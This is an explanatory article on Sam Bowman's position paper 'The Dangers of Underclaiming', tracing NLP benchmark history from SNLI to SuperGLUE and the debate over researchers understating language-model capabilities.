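# Sam Bowman's "The Dangers of Underclaiming" and his move to AI safety research

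## Benchmarks and disappointed claims in language research, 2015–2021

"The Dangers of Underclaiming" is a position paper by Samuel R. Bowman, a New York University (NYU) researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the study and building of computer systems that handle human language. Bowman circulated a first draft in October 2021 and published the paper in May 2022 at ACL, one of the field's main conferences. He argued that NLP researchers often underclaim, meaning that they describe the best current systems, whether their own or other people's, as significantly less capable than they are. He has since turned to AI safety research at NYU and the AI company Anthropic.

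Before he wrote "The Dangers of Underclaiming", Bowman had spent years building benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare systems. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) distinguish a task, meaning a skill that researchers want a system to show, from the particular set of questions meant to measure it. They add that there is no general way to prove that the questions measure the skill. Much of the trouble in this history comes from differences between the skill and what the questions measure.

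Most of the systems in question are language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network. The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, uses general text and comes before the model is adapted to a particular job. BERT, which Google released in 2018, made pretraining standard. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained the model on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked out 15% of the word pieces, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals. They then adapted copies of the model to separate tasks by training each copy on labelled examples. This step, called fine-tuning, took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

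### Building the tests

As a doctoral student at Stanford, Bowman wanted to find out how much of a sentence's meaning a neural network could handle. In *Podcast episode*, Potts (2023), who had co-supervised his doctorate, interviewed him about how the work began. Bowman chose the task of natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The best expert-written collection had about a hundred examples, as he remembered it. Another had about 5,000, and none of the ten or so best entries in a competition run by its makers used neural networks.

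So he and his colleagues made their own. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, released 570,152 sentence pairs under the name SNLI. About 2,500 paid online workers wrote them. Each worker read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Take an invented caption, "A boy in a red coat is feeding ducks beside a pond." A worker might have written:

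- "A child is feeding some animals outdoors." This follows from the caption, and its label is *entailment*.
- "A boy is feeding ducks to cheer up his sister." Perhaps he is. The label is *neutral*.
- "A boy is sleeping in his bed." This cannot describe the same picture, and the label is *contradiction*.

Four more workers then labelled about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels matched for 98% of those pairs, and all five matched for 58%.

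SNLI was large but narrow. Bowman told Potts that nearly all of it dealt with everyday photo scenes, such as people playing with children or dogs on a beach, and that systems could score impressively on it without seeming very impressive as language tools. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), from NYU, therefore introduced MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten kinds of written and spoken English. Systems could train on five of the kinds and be tested on all ten, which should have exposed any that had only learned the quirks of their training text. To Bowman's surprise, they did about as well on the unfamiliar kinds as on the familiar ones.

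GLUE, which followed in 2018, combined nine existing tests into a single average score. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), again including Bowman, chose tasks that ranged from judging whether a film review was favourable to judging whether a sentence was grammatical. Developers uploaded their systems' answers to a website, which ranked the systems. Bowman recalled that the team had nearly restricted entries to one method then in fashion, but changed its mind at the last minute. Because GLUE accepted any system that could produce answers, it was open to the pretrained models that soon dominated its rankings.

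Models quickly surpassed estimated human performance on the GLUE benchmark. The average score was 70.0 at launch in 2018, and BERT reached 80.5 that autumn. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) put human performance at 87.1 and the best model score at 83.9 as of 24 May 2019. By early July, a newer model had scored 88.4.

Nangia and Bowman called their "human performance" figure conservative because it came from non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) later reviewed such baselines and judged them unreliable. For one of the inference tests, the human score came from a majority vote among five workers on 100 questions. A system that beat that score had outperformed a small panel of briefly trained people on one format of question, which is a real achievement but much less than understanding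 English as people do.

In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) tried to restore a gap between machine and human scores. They asked the field for harder tasks, received about 30 proposals and chose eight, after dropping those on which BERT already did too well. Their strongest version of BERT averaged 71.5, against an estimated 89.8 for people, and they expected the gaps to be hard to close. Less than two years later, Bowman and Dahl reported that all eight tasks were effectively saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the ceiling to show which systems were better.

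### The Winograd task

Models took longer to do well on one of GLUE's nine tasks, which was based on Winograd schemas, than on the rest. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example: "The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too large." "It" refers to the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes it refer to the suitcase without changing the grammar.

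The GLUE version replaced the pronoun with one of the candidate nouns and required the system to decide whether the resulting sentence followed from the original. The test was awkward because it had only 634 training pairs and 146 test pairs, and about 65% of the test answers were "no". A quirk in the data also meant that a system that memorised the training sentences would tend to get related practice questions wrong.

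In 2023, Bowman remembered the first generation of GLUE papers, including BERT's, as treating the benchmark as if it had eight tasks and dismissing the ninth in a footnote as impossible. The BERT paper is milder. Devlin and colleagues left the task out of their average because of known problems with how it was built, and because every trained system so far had scored below the 65.1% achieved by always giving the most common answer. They always gave that answer for the task in their official entry.

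BERT beat the constant guess within months. Kocijan and colleagues turned each question into a sentence with a blank and compared how probable BERT found each candidate noun as the filler. With no further training, BERT scored 65.8%, barely better than the constant guess. After fine-tuning on about 1,300 similar pronoun puzzles, it scored 71.9%. The score rose to 74.7% when the researchers trained it on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences with a repeated noun hidden before fine-tuning it on the puzzles. They believed theirs was the first model to beat the constant guess. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) notes that researchers commonly used the GLUE version only after reformulating it this way. By the time the 2019 version of the SuperGLUE paper appeared, the best score was 90.4%, against roughly 96% for people.

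SuperGLUE kept a revised version of the task, and the same thing happened. BERT scored 64%, no better than always guessing the same answer. RoBERTa, a newer model in the same family, scored 89%, and Google's T5 then reached 94%.

In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020), Liu, Huang and colleagues, again including Bowman, suspected that a good part of that rise came from the way developers posed the question rather than from better reasoning. The BERT baseline had judged one candidate noun at a time, yes or no, while RoBERTa's developers had let it choose between the candidates. When Liu and colleagues kept RoBERTa and changed only the set-up, the test score moved from 80% to 86%. That is a difference of about nine answers on a test of 146 questions, and they put more weight on repeated runs on the practice data, where results ranged from random guessing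 to the best then known. RoBERTa still beat BERT when both had the same set-up, so the newer model had improved as well.

BERT's early failure owed much to the format of the question and the shortage of training data. Anyone who took it for a limit on this kind of model was soon proved wrong, but it was also a mistake to read the jump from 64% to 89% as a measure of new common sense.

### Why researchers grew wary

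By then the field had learned to distrust reports of progress, and some of the evidence came from Bowman's own datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. That should not be enough to infer how the two sentences are related, yet the classifier found the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

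The workers' wording gave clues to the correct label. They used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" in captions that were certainly true, often added a purpose to those that were merely possible, and used a negative or described someone sleeping in those that were false. The invented captions about the boy and the ducks follow all these habits, so a reader who knew them could label all three without seeing the caption about the pond. The instructions may be partly to blame, since their own example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

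Gururangan and colleagues, including Bowman, concluded that the field had overestimated the success of its models. Their figures partly support this. The best of three leading systems scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, but 93.4% on the questions that could be answered from the clues and 72.7% on the others. The 20-point drop is large, but a score of 72.7% on the harder questions means that the system was not relying on the clues alone.

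In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had picked up a crude rule of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. The rule usually works. They counted 2,158 cases in the MultiNLI training data that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. So they generated thousands of sentence pairs on which it fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" followed by "The doctor paid the actor." BERT and three older models, all with high scores on MultiNLI, mostly got fewer than 10% of such cases right, while random guessing would get half. BERT got none right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

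This result was strong evidence against treating a high MultiNLI score as a sign of understanding, but weaker evidence about what neural networks could ever learn. McCoy and colleagues pointed out that BERT did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, and they attributed much of the failure to the training data. Adding examples of the kind that had caused trouble made the failures less severe. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had reported a similarly disappointing result for reading-comprehension systems in 2017, and it became common for such findings to follow a record score.

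Bowman and Dahl concluded in 2021 that "Benchmarking for NLU [natural language understanding] is broken". Systems that experts could easily trip up were scoring so close to the maximum that the benchmarks could not measure any further improvement. They set out four conditions for a sound benchmark and believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad task met all four.

The first condition is validity, meaning that a higher score should be strong evidence of greater skill, which the shortcut findings had put in doubt. The answers marked correct must also be reliable. Most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some people have seriously argued that it does. Earlier research had found that about 20% of examples in several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous. On such questions a model can learn to predict the majority's answer,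 while each human annotator gives their own opinion. The model may then be rated "superhuman" for reasons that have little to do with language.

The third condition is that a benchmark must have enough test questions to detect small improvements. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, as does raising it from 98% to 98.1%. But the second change is a tenth as large in absolute terms, and detecting it reliably takes about a hundred times as many questions. Bowman and Dahl estimated that a dataset of 500,000 examples, each with ten human labels, would cost over $1 million even on optimistic assumptions. Finally, a benchmark should discourage social bias. SuperGLUE required users to compute a measure of gender bias, but most papers that reported SuperGLUE test scores omitted it.

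One popular remedy for misleadingly high scores was to fill a test set with questions that some existing model got wrong. Bowman and Dahl rejected this approach, arguing that it guarantees low scores even if the test doesn't measure the right skill. They wanted better conventional benchmarks instead.

### The October 2021 draft

Bowman took up the wider form of that worry a few months later in a draft called "When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution". He shared it on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. He described the paper as an attempt to introduce general NLP researchers to concerns about AI risk. He had the impression, from a few discussions at conferences, that a large majority of active researchers either did not know the arguments or did not see their connection to language models.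 He asked for criticism and said he would submit the paper to ACL in a month.

Bowman raised the dangers of advanced AI by criticizing how researchers cited one another's results. He called the argument slightly odd, since it took several steps to connect those dangers with debates already active in NLP. The issues were connected because researchers who believed that language models hardly worked had little reason to worry about what more powerful ones might do.

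The published version replaced a title that warned about the fight against hype with *The Dangers of Underclaiming: Reasons for Caution When Reporting How NLP Systems Fail*, which names the fault Bowman thought that fight had produced. Bowman (2021) still counts hype as a real and harmful problem. He also grants that the pessimists had cause, since extreme scepticism towards an impressive score is rational when such scores are usually followed by disappointment. He objects to pessimistic claims that go beyond the evidence. He later told Potts that colleagues treated overstating a system's abilities as deeply irresponsible, but understating them as excusable or even desirable. He wrote the paper for those colleagues, not as advice on talking to the press.

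"The Dangers of Underclaiming" is a limited self-critique. Bowman writes as a member of the field, about "our" claims and "our" credibility. He had helped build the benchmarks whose scores misled people, and had co-written one of the papers that led researchers to doubt them. But his examples of underclaiming come from other people's papers, and he does not present the work as a confession. He could have included the prediction he and his SuperGLUE co-authors made in 2019 that the remaining gaps between machines and people would be hard to close. By April 2021 he was reporting that those gaps had gone.

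## The paper's evidence that researchers understated what models could do

Bowman supports his charge with four case studies of how NLP researchers describe and cite results. Authors cite old failures as if they were current, analysts study models two or three years old, and readers treat an argument about the word "meaning" as a claim about performance. The fourth case concerns test sets made up of one model's mistakes. An author who cites the wrong evidence may still be right, so each case needs evidence about the systems as well as the citation.

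### Old failures cited as current ones

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested systems on SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. They wrote a program that added a distracting sentence to each passage. Suppose a passage says the town library opened in 1911, and the question asks when it opened. The program might add "The village museum opened in 1954." Such sentences fooled many of the best systems of the time but not people.

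Jia and Liang built two versions of the test. For AddSent, they tried several distracting sentences on a system and kept the one that made its answer worst. For AddOneSent, they added a single sentence without first testing it on the system. Bowman compared the results for ReasoNet, the best SQuAD system in Jia and Liang's study, with later results for two pretrained models. The results are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

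| Test set | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

ReasoNet fell 61 points short of a perfect score on AddSent and 50 points short on AddOneSent. Two years later, XLNet fell 31 and 23 points short, roughly halving the errors. Bowman concluded that there was no reason to expect current systems to fail in the same way or to the same degree as those of 2017.

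The figures support Bowman's claim that newer models fail less badly, but they give weaker support to his claim that the models no longer fail in the same way. A sentence that people ignore still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, so the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared. The table also stops in 2019, and Bowman knew of no results for newer systems, so his implied claim about the models of 2021 is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

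Bowman's main example of a misleading citation comes from an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, one of the researchers who had shown BERT failing on sentence pairs with swapped subjects and objects. Linzen cited Jia and Liang's 2017 result to support the claim that the behaviour of "current deep learning systems" is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans" on data unlike their training data. But Jia and Liang had tested no pretrained models, because their study came before pretraining became dominant in the field. Bowman found similar statements in other highly cited papers from the previous two years.

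The citation is clearly bad, but it is less clear that the claim is false, since Linzen could have cited his own work on BERT from the year before. Bowman thanks Linzen for comments on a draft and Jia for conversations that helped shape the argument, so his criticism does not seem to have been hostile.

### Analysis that trails the models

A milder version of the problem affects work on pretrained models. Developers announce a model's successes first, and other researchers publish studies of its weaknesses well afterwards. Bowman measured this lag in a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, another of the field's main conferences. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median time between a model's release and the publication of the analysis was nearly three years. After peer review of his own paper, he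 repeated the exercise for EMNLP, a conference held in late 2021, and found a median of two years.

He grants that researchers can have good reasons for delay. Careful analysis is slow, and researchers who want to explain a known effect have an incentive to use a model they can reproduce it on. He is less sympathetic to studies that test only BERT. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two newer models, have nearly the same design and programming interface, so a researcher could usually run the same analysis on them unchanged.

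Bowman shows how much that might matter with SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd task, on which BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa scored 96%. A reader who knew only the BERT result would have badly misjudged the state of the art.

But some of the gap between BERT and DeBERTa may come from the format of the question. Bowman had already co-written the 2020 study that traced part of an earlier rise in scores on this task to the format, and the BERT baseline used the harder one. He gives the two scores without mentioning this possibility. DeBERTa's 96% still shows that a model of this general kind could do the task.

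People can underestimate what models can do when they survey a body of research and compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of an earlier generation. The failures can look so severe that readers stop believing in the successes. A paper that correctly reports that BERT fails at something does not itself make this mistake. Bowman's sample shows that the conditions for the mistake existed, but not how many people made it.

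### An argument about meaning

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. Bowman explains their argument using a definition of meaning as the relationship between language and a reality outside language. Text contains only the words, which Bender and Koller call "form", so a system with access only to text has no way to learn how the words connect to the world. Bowman calls the proof straightforward and convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning, but not all.

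He then argues that this conclusion does not, on its own, predict how well a system will do on tasks that take place entirely in language. A translation program could build a rich internal model of the world and consult it whenever it interprets a sentence. If it developed that model from text alone, it would still translate without meaning in this sense, however good its translations were. The conclusion also doesn't justify strong predictions about systems trained on something besides text, such as images, or about language models that developers have fine-tuned to produce labels.

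Several papers cited Bender and Koller as though they had measured performance. Utama and colleagues (2020) cited them for the finding that large fine-tuned models are "simply better in leveraging biased patterns" than earlier ones and have not captured a better notion of language understanding. Only experiments could establish such a claim about how particular models get their scores. Experiments on Bowman's own SNLI dataset gave some support to the claim that models exploit biased patterns, but not to the claim that they do nothing more, since even a system from before BERT had correctly labelled most of the questions that lacked the usual clues.

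Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) made a different mistake. They cited Bender and Koller as having shown that it is impossible to learn the meaning of language from form alone, and used this to motivate a new regularisation technique, a change to training that discourages a model from fitting its data in unwanted ways. But their model still learned from text alone. If Bender and Koller's argument is sound, no such technique can solve the problem they described, so any problem it does solve must be a different one.

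The logical error is easiest to see in this case. Bowman doesn't need test results to show that the citing authors drew a conclusion that does not follow. He gives none, so the case offers no evidence on whether they also underestimated what the models could do.

### Tests made from a model's mistakes

An adversarially collected test set consists of examples that a particular system gets wrong. Typically, researchers pay people to write questions while a model answers them live, reward the writers for finding failures, and keep the failures as the test. Bowman and Dahl had already rejected this as a way to build benchmarks. In "The Dangers of Underclaiming", Bowman goes further and calls absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

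For example, suppose model A answers 95% of 10,000 questions correctly, and the researchers keep only the 500 it got wrong as their test. Model B is weaker and gets 10% of all the questions wrong, but its errors are independent of A's. Model C is an improved copy of A that fixes 100 of the 500 errors and makes no new ones.

| Model | Accuracy on all 10,000 questions | Score on the 500 that A got wrong |
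|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% |
| B | 90% | about 90% |
| C | 96% | 20% |

C is the best of the three, but it scores far below B because it resembles A. In his talk slides, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman calls such patterns "ranking artifacts", meaning predictable patterns in the rankings that do not come from ability. He adds that common data-collection tools make it easy to accidentally tilt debatable questions against the target model.

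A would score zero however good it was, as long as it made some errors. Bowman points out that the same procedure could give a careful person a zero. In many language-understanding datasets, a large share of the disagreements between annotators come from differences of judgement, such as whether a burrito is a sandwich. The dataset treats the majority's answer as correct, so a well-qualified annotator who sometimes sides with the minority is marked wrong on those questions. A researcher could collect them into a test on which that annotator scores 0% despite being able to read English.

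"Meaningless" is nevertheless a little strong. In the example, B's score on the filtered test matches its true accuracy because its errors are independent of A's. Researchers cannot count on that independence, since real models often share training data and design, and a question that one gets wrong is likely to be harder than average for the others. The failures are also real, and a set of 500 can show what kinds of question give a model trouble, though not how often it would fail on ordinary text. Bowman accepts much of this in his slides, where he sees promise in the method for collecting training data, studying how a model behaves, and comparing the robustness of a known set of models.

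Bowman complains that authors quote the scores without explaining how the test was made. Much of his evidence concerns a 2020 dataset by Nie and colleagues, in which the test questions had all fooled a model. He found one paper that cited the results to show that language models ignore negation and another that cited them to show that examples involving numerical reasoning are difficult, but neither mentioned how the questions were chosen.

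He also criticises a prominent 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They described a related form of filtering as a way to remove misleading clues from test data, and cited the resulting scores to argue that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems based on language models. The filter, AFLite, discards examples that an ensemble of weak models can easily solve. Bowman concedes that this avoids the most direct form of the 0% problem, but says it can still distort absolute scores to any extent. Removing clues is a legitimate aim, but a low score afterwards may reflect either the loss of the clues or the choice of hard and debatable questions, and readers can't determine which from the score alone.

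### How common was the fault?

In the abstract of the published version, Bowman says that researchers "often" play down the field's successes and that this has produced "many" misleading or false claims. His case studies establish that such claims existed, including in influential papers, but not how common they were. He looked for misleading citations and quoted the ones he found, without counting the papers that cited the same results properly. He plots yearly citations of Jia and Liang and says that many of the citing papers are misleading, but doesn't say what proportion.

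The NAACL sample has the advantage of being random, but it is very small. If five papers out of ten study only BERT, the true share among all such papers could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to about four fifths. The sample also measures how old the studied models are, not how accurately the papers describe them. To estimate how common underclaiming was, someone would have to draw citing papers at random, compare each claim with the best results available when it was written, and count the claims that understated those results.

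Beese, Altunbaş and colleagues (2022) came closest to a large-scale measurement in *Did AI get more negative recently?*, which was partly motivated by Bowman's paper. They and their annotators read the titles and abstracts of 1,550 papers and rated each paper's stance towards earlier work from −1 to +1. A paper that mainly says existing datasets or methods are flawed gets a negative score, and one that builds on earlier work and reports better results gets a positive score. The team trained a language model on these ratings and used it to rate more than 41,000 NLP and machine learning papers from 1984 to 2021.

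Fewer than 4% of the papers were classified as negative. In NLP the share doubled from 2% in 2015 to 4% in the most recent years, and the negative papers also became harsher. Critical papers were even more common in the 1980s. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the classifier sometimes mislabeled sharp criticism as a positive contribution, especially when the abstract ended by announcing a new dataset.

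Beese and colleagues mistakenly equate Bowman's "underclaiming papers" with their own negative papers. Their classifier measures how critical an abstract is but cannot check whether the criticism is true. Their prime example of a negative paper reports that BERT's 77% on a test of argument comprehension came entirely from statistical cues in the data. If that is correct, the paper did not understate what BERT could do.

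The method would also miss much of what Bowman objects to. Jang and Lukasiewicz, for instance, misused the argument about meaning to introduce their own technique, and an abstract that presents a new technique normally counts as positive. When Beese and colleagues checked 20 papers by hand, a paper's overall stance tended to match the tone of its individual citations, with a correlation of 0.62. But they chose those 20 from the two extremes of the scale, and a citation's tone doesn't show whether it is accurate.

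The study confirms that criticism of earlier work grew in NLP after 2015, as Bowman had said, though it remained a small part of the literature. The study does not establish how much of the criticism was wrong. Negative papers also drew more citations than the average paper of the same year. This bears on Bowman's worry because, if authors repeat such results without naming the model that failed, a single accurate study can lead to many misleading sentences.

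### The dispute over motives

When Bowman posted his draft on the Alignment Forum in October 2021, one commenter accepted his criticisms of particular papers but doubted his explanation that underclaiming was a misguided attempt to fight hype. The commenter replied that academics understate earlier work in many fields, including ones without hype. In the commenter's view, they do this because they want their own methods to look better by comparison, because they want to be solving a problem nobody has solved, and because they cite carelessly, copying old descriptions of results they have not looked at closely.

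These motives fit some of Bowman's examples better than his own account does. Zhang and colleagues (2020) cited Jia and Liang's 2017 result as a problem and then offered a method for dealing with it. As the commenter pointed out, saying that language systems cannot do something and then presenting one that can would be a strange way to calm expectations. Another of the examples, by Xu and colleagues, was a broad review that summarised the 2017 result alongside many others, and carelessness seems the most likely explanation.

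Another commenter gave the example of *Delphi* (2021), in which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues had just introduced a model that judges everyday actions. For instance, it judges killing a bear acceptable if done to save your child, but not to please your child. They trained it on 1.7 million human judgements. In the abstract, they report that people accepted 92.1% of its answers, "in stark contrast" to 52.3% for GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger general model, and suggest that scale alone does not give language models human values.

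The 52.3% was for GPT-3 with no examples to learn from. In the introduction, though not in the abstract, Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-3 reached 83.9% after they worked on the prompt, which included up to 30 sample judgements. That reduces Delphi's lead from 40 points to about 8. The lower figure also came from a different procedure, in which the researchers took whichever of a few fixed labels GPT-3 gave the highest probability, rather than having it write an answer. On a harder set of questions, gathered partly by asking people what they would want to ask such a system, human judges accepted 80.6% of Delphi's answers and 75.8% of GPT-3's. Delphi was still better, but the abstract makes GPT-3 look much worse than the full results justify.

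Jiang and colleagues compared their system with a rival at its weakest, which understated what the rival could do and made their own system look more impressive. They did disclose the rival's better result, and nothing in their paper shows that they meant to mislead.

Bowman largely agreed with the objection. He said an earlier draft had made much the same point, and he conceded that his newer framing was "a little bit too charitable", to the point of implying implausible things about some authors' motives. He made the change partly because the paper had to scold a lot of people, and they were less likely to stop reading if it described their motives generously. Explaining the other incentives properly would also have taken more space than he had.

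His more substantial defence was that a growing part of NLP research, possibly a majority by then, consisted of analysis and new datasets, whose authors have no rival model to promote. This fits Linzen's paper and the one by Bender, Gebru and colleagues better than the commenter's account does. Neither explanation covers all of Bowman's examples, and he had no direct evidence of what any of the authors intended.

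The published abstract still describes underclaiming as well-meaning and often a response to hype. But Bowman took up another of the commenter's points, which he said he had not thought of. He now wrote that a field is likely to waste its time "solving problems that it doesn't actually have" if it lets misleading claims stand.

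## Why Bowman thought understatement harmful, and how researchers replied

The simplest harm Bowman attributes to underclaiming is wasted effort, which he covers in half a sentence. He adds in the same sentence that the field is likely to lose credibility with funders, reporters and companies. Much of his argument about harm depends on that loss.

### Credibility and preparation

The present-day harms he had in mind came mostly from bias. Companies were using language systems for jobs such as content moderation and résumé screening, although typical systems showed serious racial and gender biases. Bowman knew of no reliable way to remove these biases and saw no reason to think larger models would be free of them. He thought researchers had a duty to warn these companies, and to pressure them if warnings failed.

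Bowman thinks that a researcher who tries to stop a harmful deployment by stressing how badly the system works can easily see the effort backfire. Suppose a firm uses a language model to sort job applications. The managers find that it saves time and picks good candidates, but it also rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. A researcher tells them that such models do not understand language. They have watched this one do what they wanted for months, so they decide that she doesn't know what she is talking about and ignore her when she adds that the model discriminates.

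Bowman observes that some systems serve their operators while harming other people, which is certainly true. He also predicts that operators will stop trusting critics who have understated a system's abilities, but he cites no survey, experiment or case history on this. The managers' behaviour may also have another explanation. Bowman points out that the operator is often not the one being harmed, and a firm that suffers none of the harm may ignore an accurate critic just as readily. Underclaiming matters only where a more credible critic would have changed the operator's decision. One of the deployments he cites is a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped and that had shown bias against women, but he does not ask what persuaded the company to drop it.

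When a reader of the draft on the Alignment Forum asked about an empirical basis, Bowman called this "a missed opportunity" that he had lacked the time and expertise to pursue. He thought other applied fields had probably gone through something similar, but he knew of no good analogies. He suspected that the history and sociology of science would be worth a closer look.

In 2023 Bowman told Potts that, as he got closer to the companies building large models, he saw more clearly a risk that they would not take capable academic researchers seriously. People there might conclude that academics were not interested in progress that was really happening. Potts, who like Bowman was speaking only from his own experience, felt that the outside world was by then taking researchers very seriously.

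Finally, Bowman expected language systems to keep improving even if research slowed, because cheaper computing would allow larger training runs. He foresaw upheaval in education, medicine and law, and more effective mass surveillance and misinformation. People who underrate present systems, he argued, are likely to prepare for these changes too late and will struggle to convince others that preparation is urgent. He extended this argument to catastrophic risks.

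This part of the argument depends less on guesses about psychology. Someone who judges the pace of progress correctly but underestimates what models can do now will also underestimate what they can do next year. But it is unproven that the wording of academic papers had much influence on anyone's preparations, and a ministry or company can try a model for itself.

### A rule for reporting failures

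Bowman's main remedy is a rule of thumb for authors and reviewers. He modelled it on the "Bender Rule", which asks researchers to name the language they are studying. Emily Bender, after whom it is named, co-wrote two of the papers that figure in his case studies. Under Bowman's rule, anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make clear:

- what kind of model failed;
- whether that model is much weaker than the best available;
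- whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

Bowman deliberately left successes out of his rule. Developers try to preserve successes and fix failures from one generation of models to the next, so an old success probably still holds, while an old failure may not. That is a good reason to ask how strong a failed model was, but a weaker reason to ask about the test's design only when a model fails. A test can make a model look better than it is as well as worse, and Bowman's SNLI made models look better because its workers' wording gave away the answers. He concedes that a matching rule for successes could be helpful.

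He also proposed that reviewers hold negative claims to the standard of evidence they already apply to positive ones. He wanted better benchmarks, to give people firmer grounds for believing a good score, and better software, to let analysts easily rerun an old study on a new model. Public rankings could include such analyses automatically. He wanted better forecasts of what larger models would do, so that researchers could prepare tests in advance. Most successful forecasts so far had predicted a model's training error, which is hard to translate into recognisable skills.

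The rule can be tried on a recent benchmark from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family.

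Kelly and colleagues satisfy the first two parts of the rule by naming their models and distinguishing the frontier systems from the "fast-tier" ones. They also disclose how they chose the questions. They built each family of questions from a seed question that at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had answered wrong at least once in four attempts. The seed also had to have "Shock Value", meaning that a failure on it would look absurd. The abstract mentions the shock value but not that a model had to have already failed, so an author who cites the paper from its abstract could easily break the third part of the rule.

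The filter kept a question if at least one of 20 answers, four from each of five models, was wrong. This is much less strict than keeping only a model's mistakes. If every model were right 98% of the time and their errors were independent, about a third of all candidate questions would be kept. But the filter favours questions that models answer inconsistently, and the benchmark measures inconsistency, so the 85.8% does not estimate how dependable these models are on easy questions in general.

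A careful citation would mention that the questions were developed from ones that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly in mid-2026. The claim "The best models fail one easy question in seven" omits this. It is also false, because the models failed one in seven question families under a strict standard, but only 2% to 4% of single attempts.

### Potts's objection

Potts agreed that researchers should aim for accuracy, but he worried about people who already trusted unsuitable systems. He described the kind of message he receives, from someone who is using a Stanford sentiment model to make predictions about job applicants and cannot get the software to run. The model was trained on film reviews and contains no information about professional life, so Potts wants to tell the sender to abandon the project. He expected to hear next from a lawyer hoping to use ChatGPT on contracts.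 He said a flat "no way" might prevent real harm, even if it was a slight understatement, since some version of the project would probably work.

Bowman replied that his paper was about how researchers talk to one another, not to outsiders. He agreed that hype led to foolish deployments. In the job-applicant case, he thought researchers could point to rigorous evidence that the system would go wrong, so they had no need to exaggerate.

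He is right about that example, since "This model was trained on film reviews" is both accurate and discouraging. But his answer fits poorly with his own paper, where the people who stop listening are operators of deployed systems, who are outside the research community. If underclaiming does its harm among them, what researchers tell outsiders matters at least as much as what they tell one another.

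Bowman and Potts were also thinking of different systems. Bowman's operator has a product that works for its intended purpose but harms somebody else, while Potts's correspondent has one that cannot do the job at all and hasn't yet seen it run. Researchers lose no credibility by telling such a person that the system doesn't work, because it is true. How far Bowman's warning applies to deployed systems therefore depends on how many of them work as their operators believe, and he gives no estimate. He does say that overclaiming can encourage reckless deployment in high-stakes settings.

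Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, used Bowman's term "underclaiming" against the view that these models only predict the next word. On that view, asking a model for the capital of the Netherlands is really asking which word is likely to come next, and we should not say that the model knows the answer. Van Dijk and colleagues replied that models trained on this simple task still develop internal representations of grammar and of relations between concepts. They cited Bowman's concern that underclaiming could hinder research into how the models work, and added that it could discourage people from using models to study human language.

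This use of the term is broader than Bowman's. He was concerned with inaccurate claims about what systems can do, but a person could believe that a model "only" predicts words and still report every test score correctly. Van Dijk and colleagues also offer no new evidence that underclaiming does harm.

### The dispute over negation

Potts told Bowman that he winced when people cited a 2017 paper to say that models could not handle negation. Yet the two had argued on Twitter in autumn 2022, when Bowman said that language models were good at reasoning about negation and Potts said that they were not. They worked out that they had different tests in mind. Bowman's prompts were like little stories for the model to continue, while Potts was asking the model to reason like a specialist in formal meaning.

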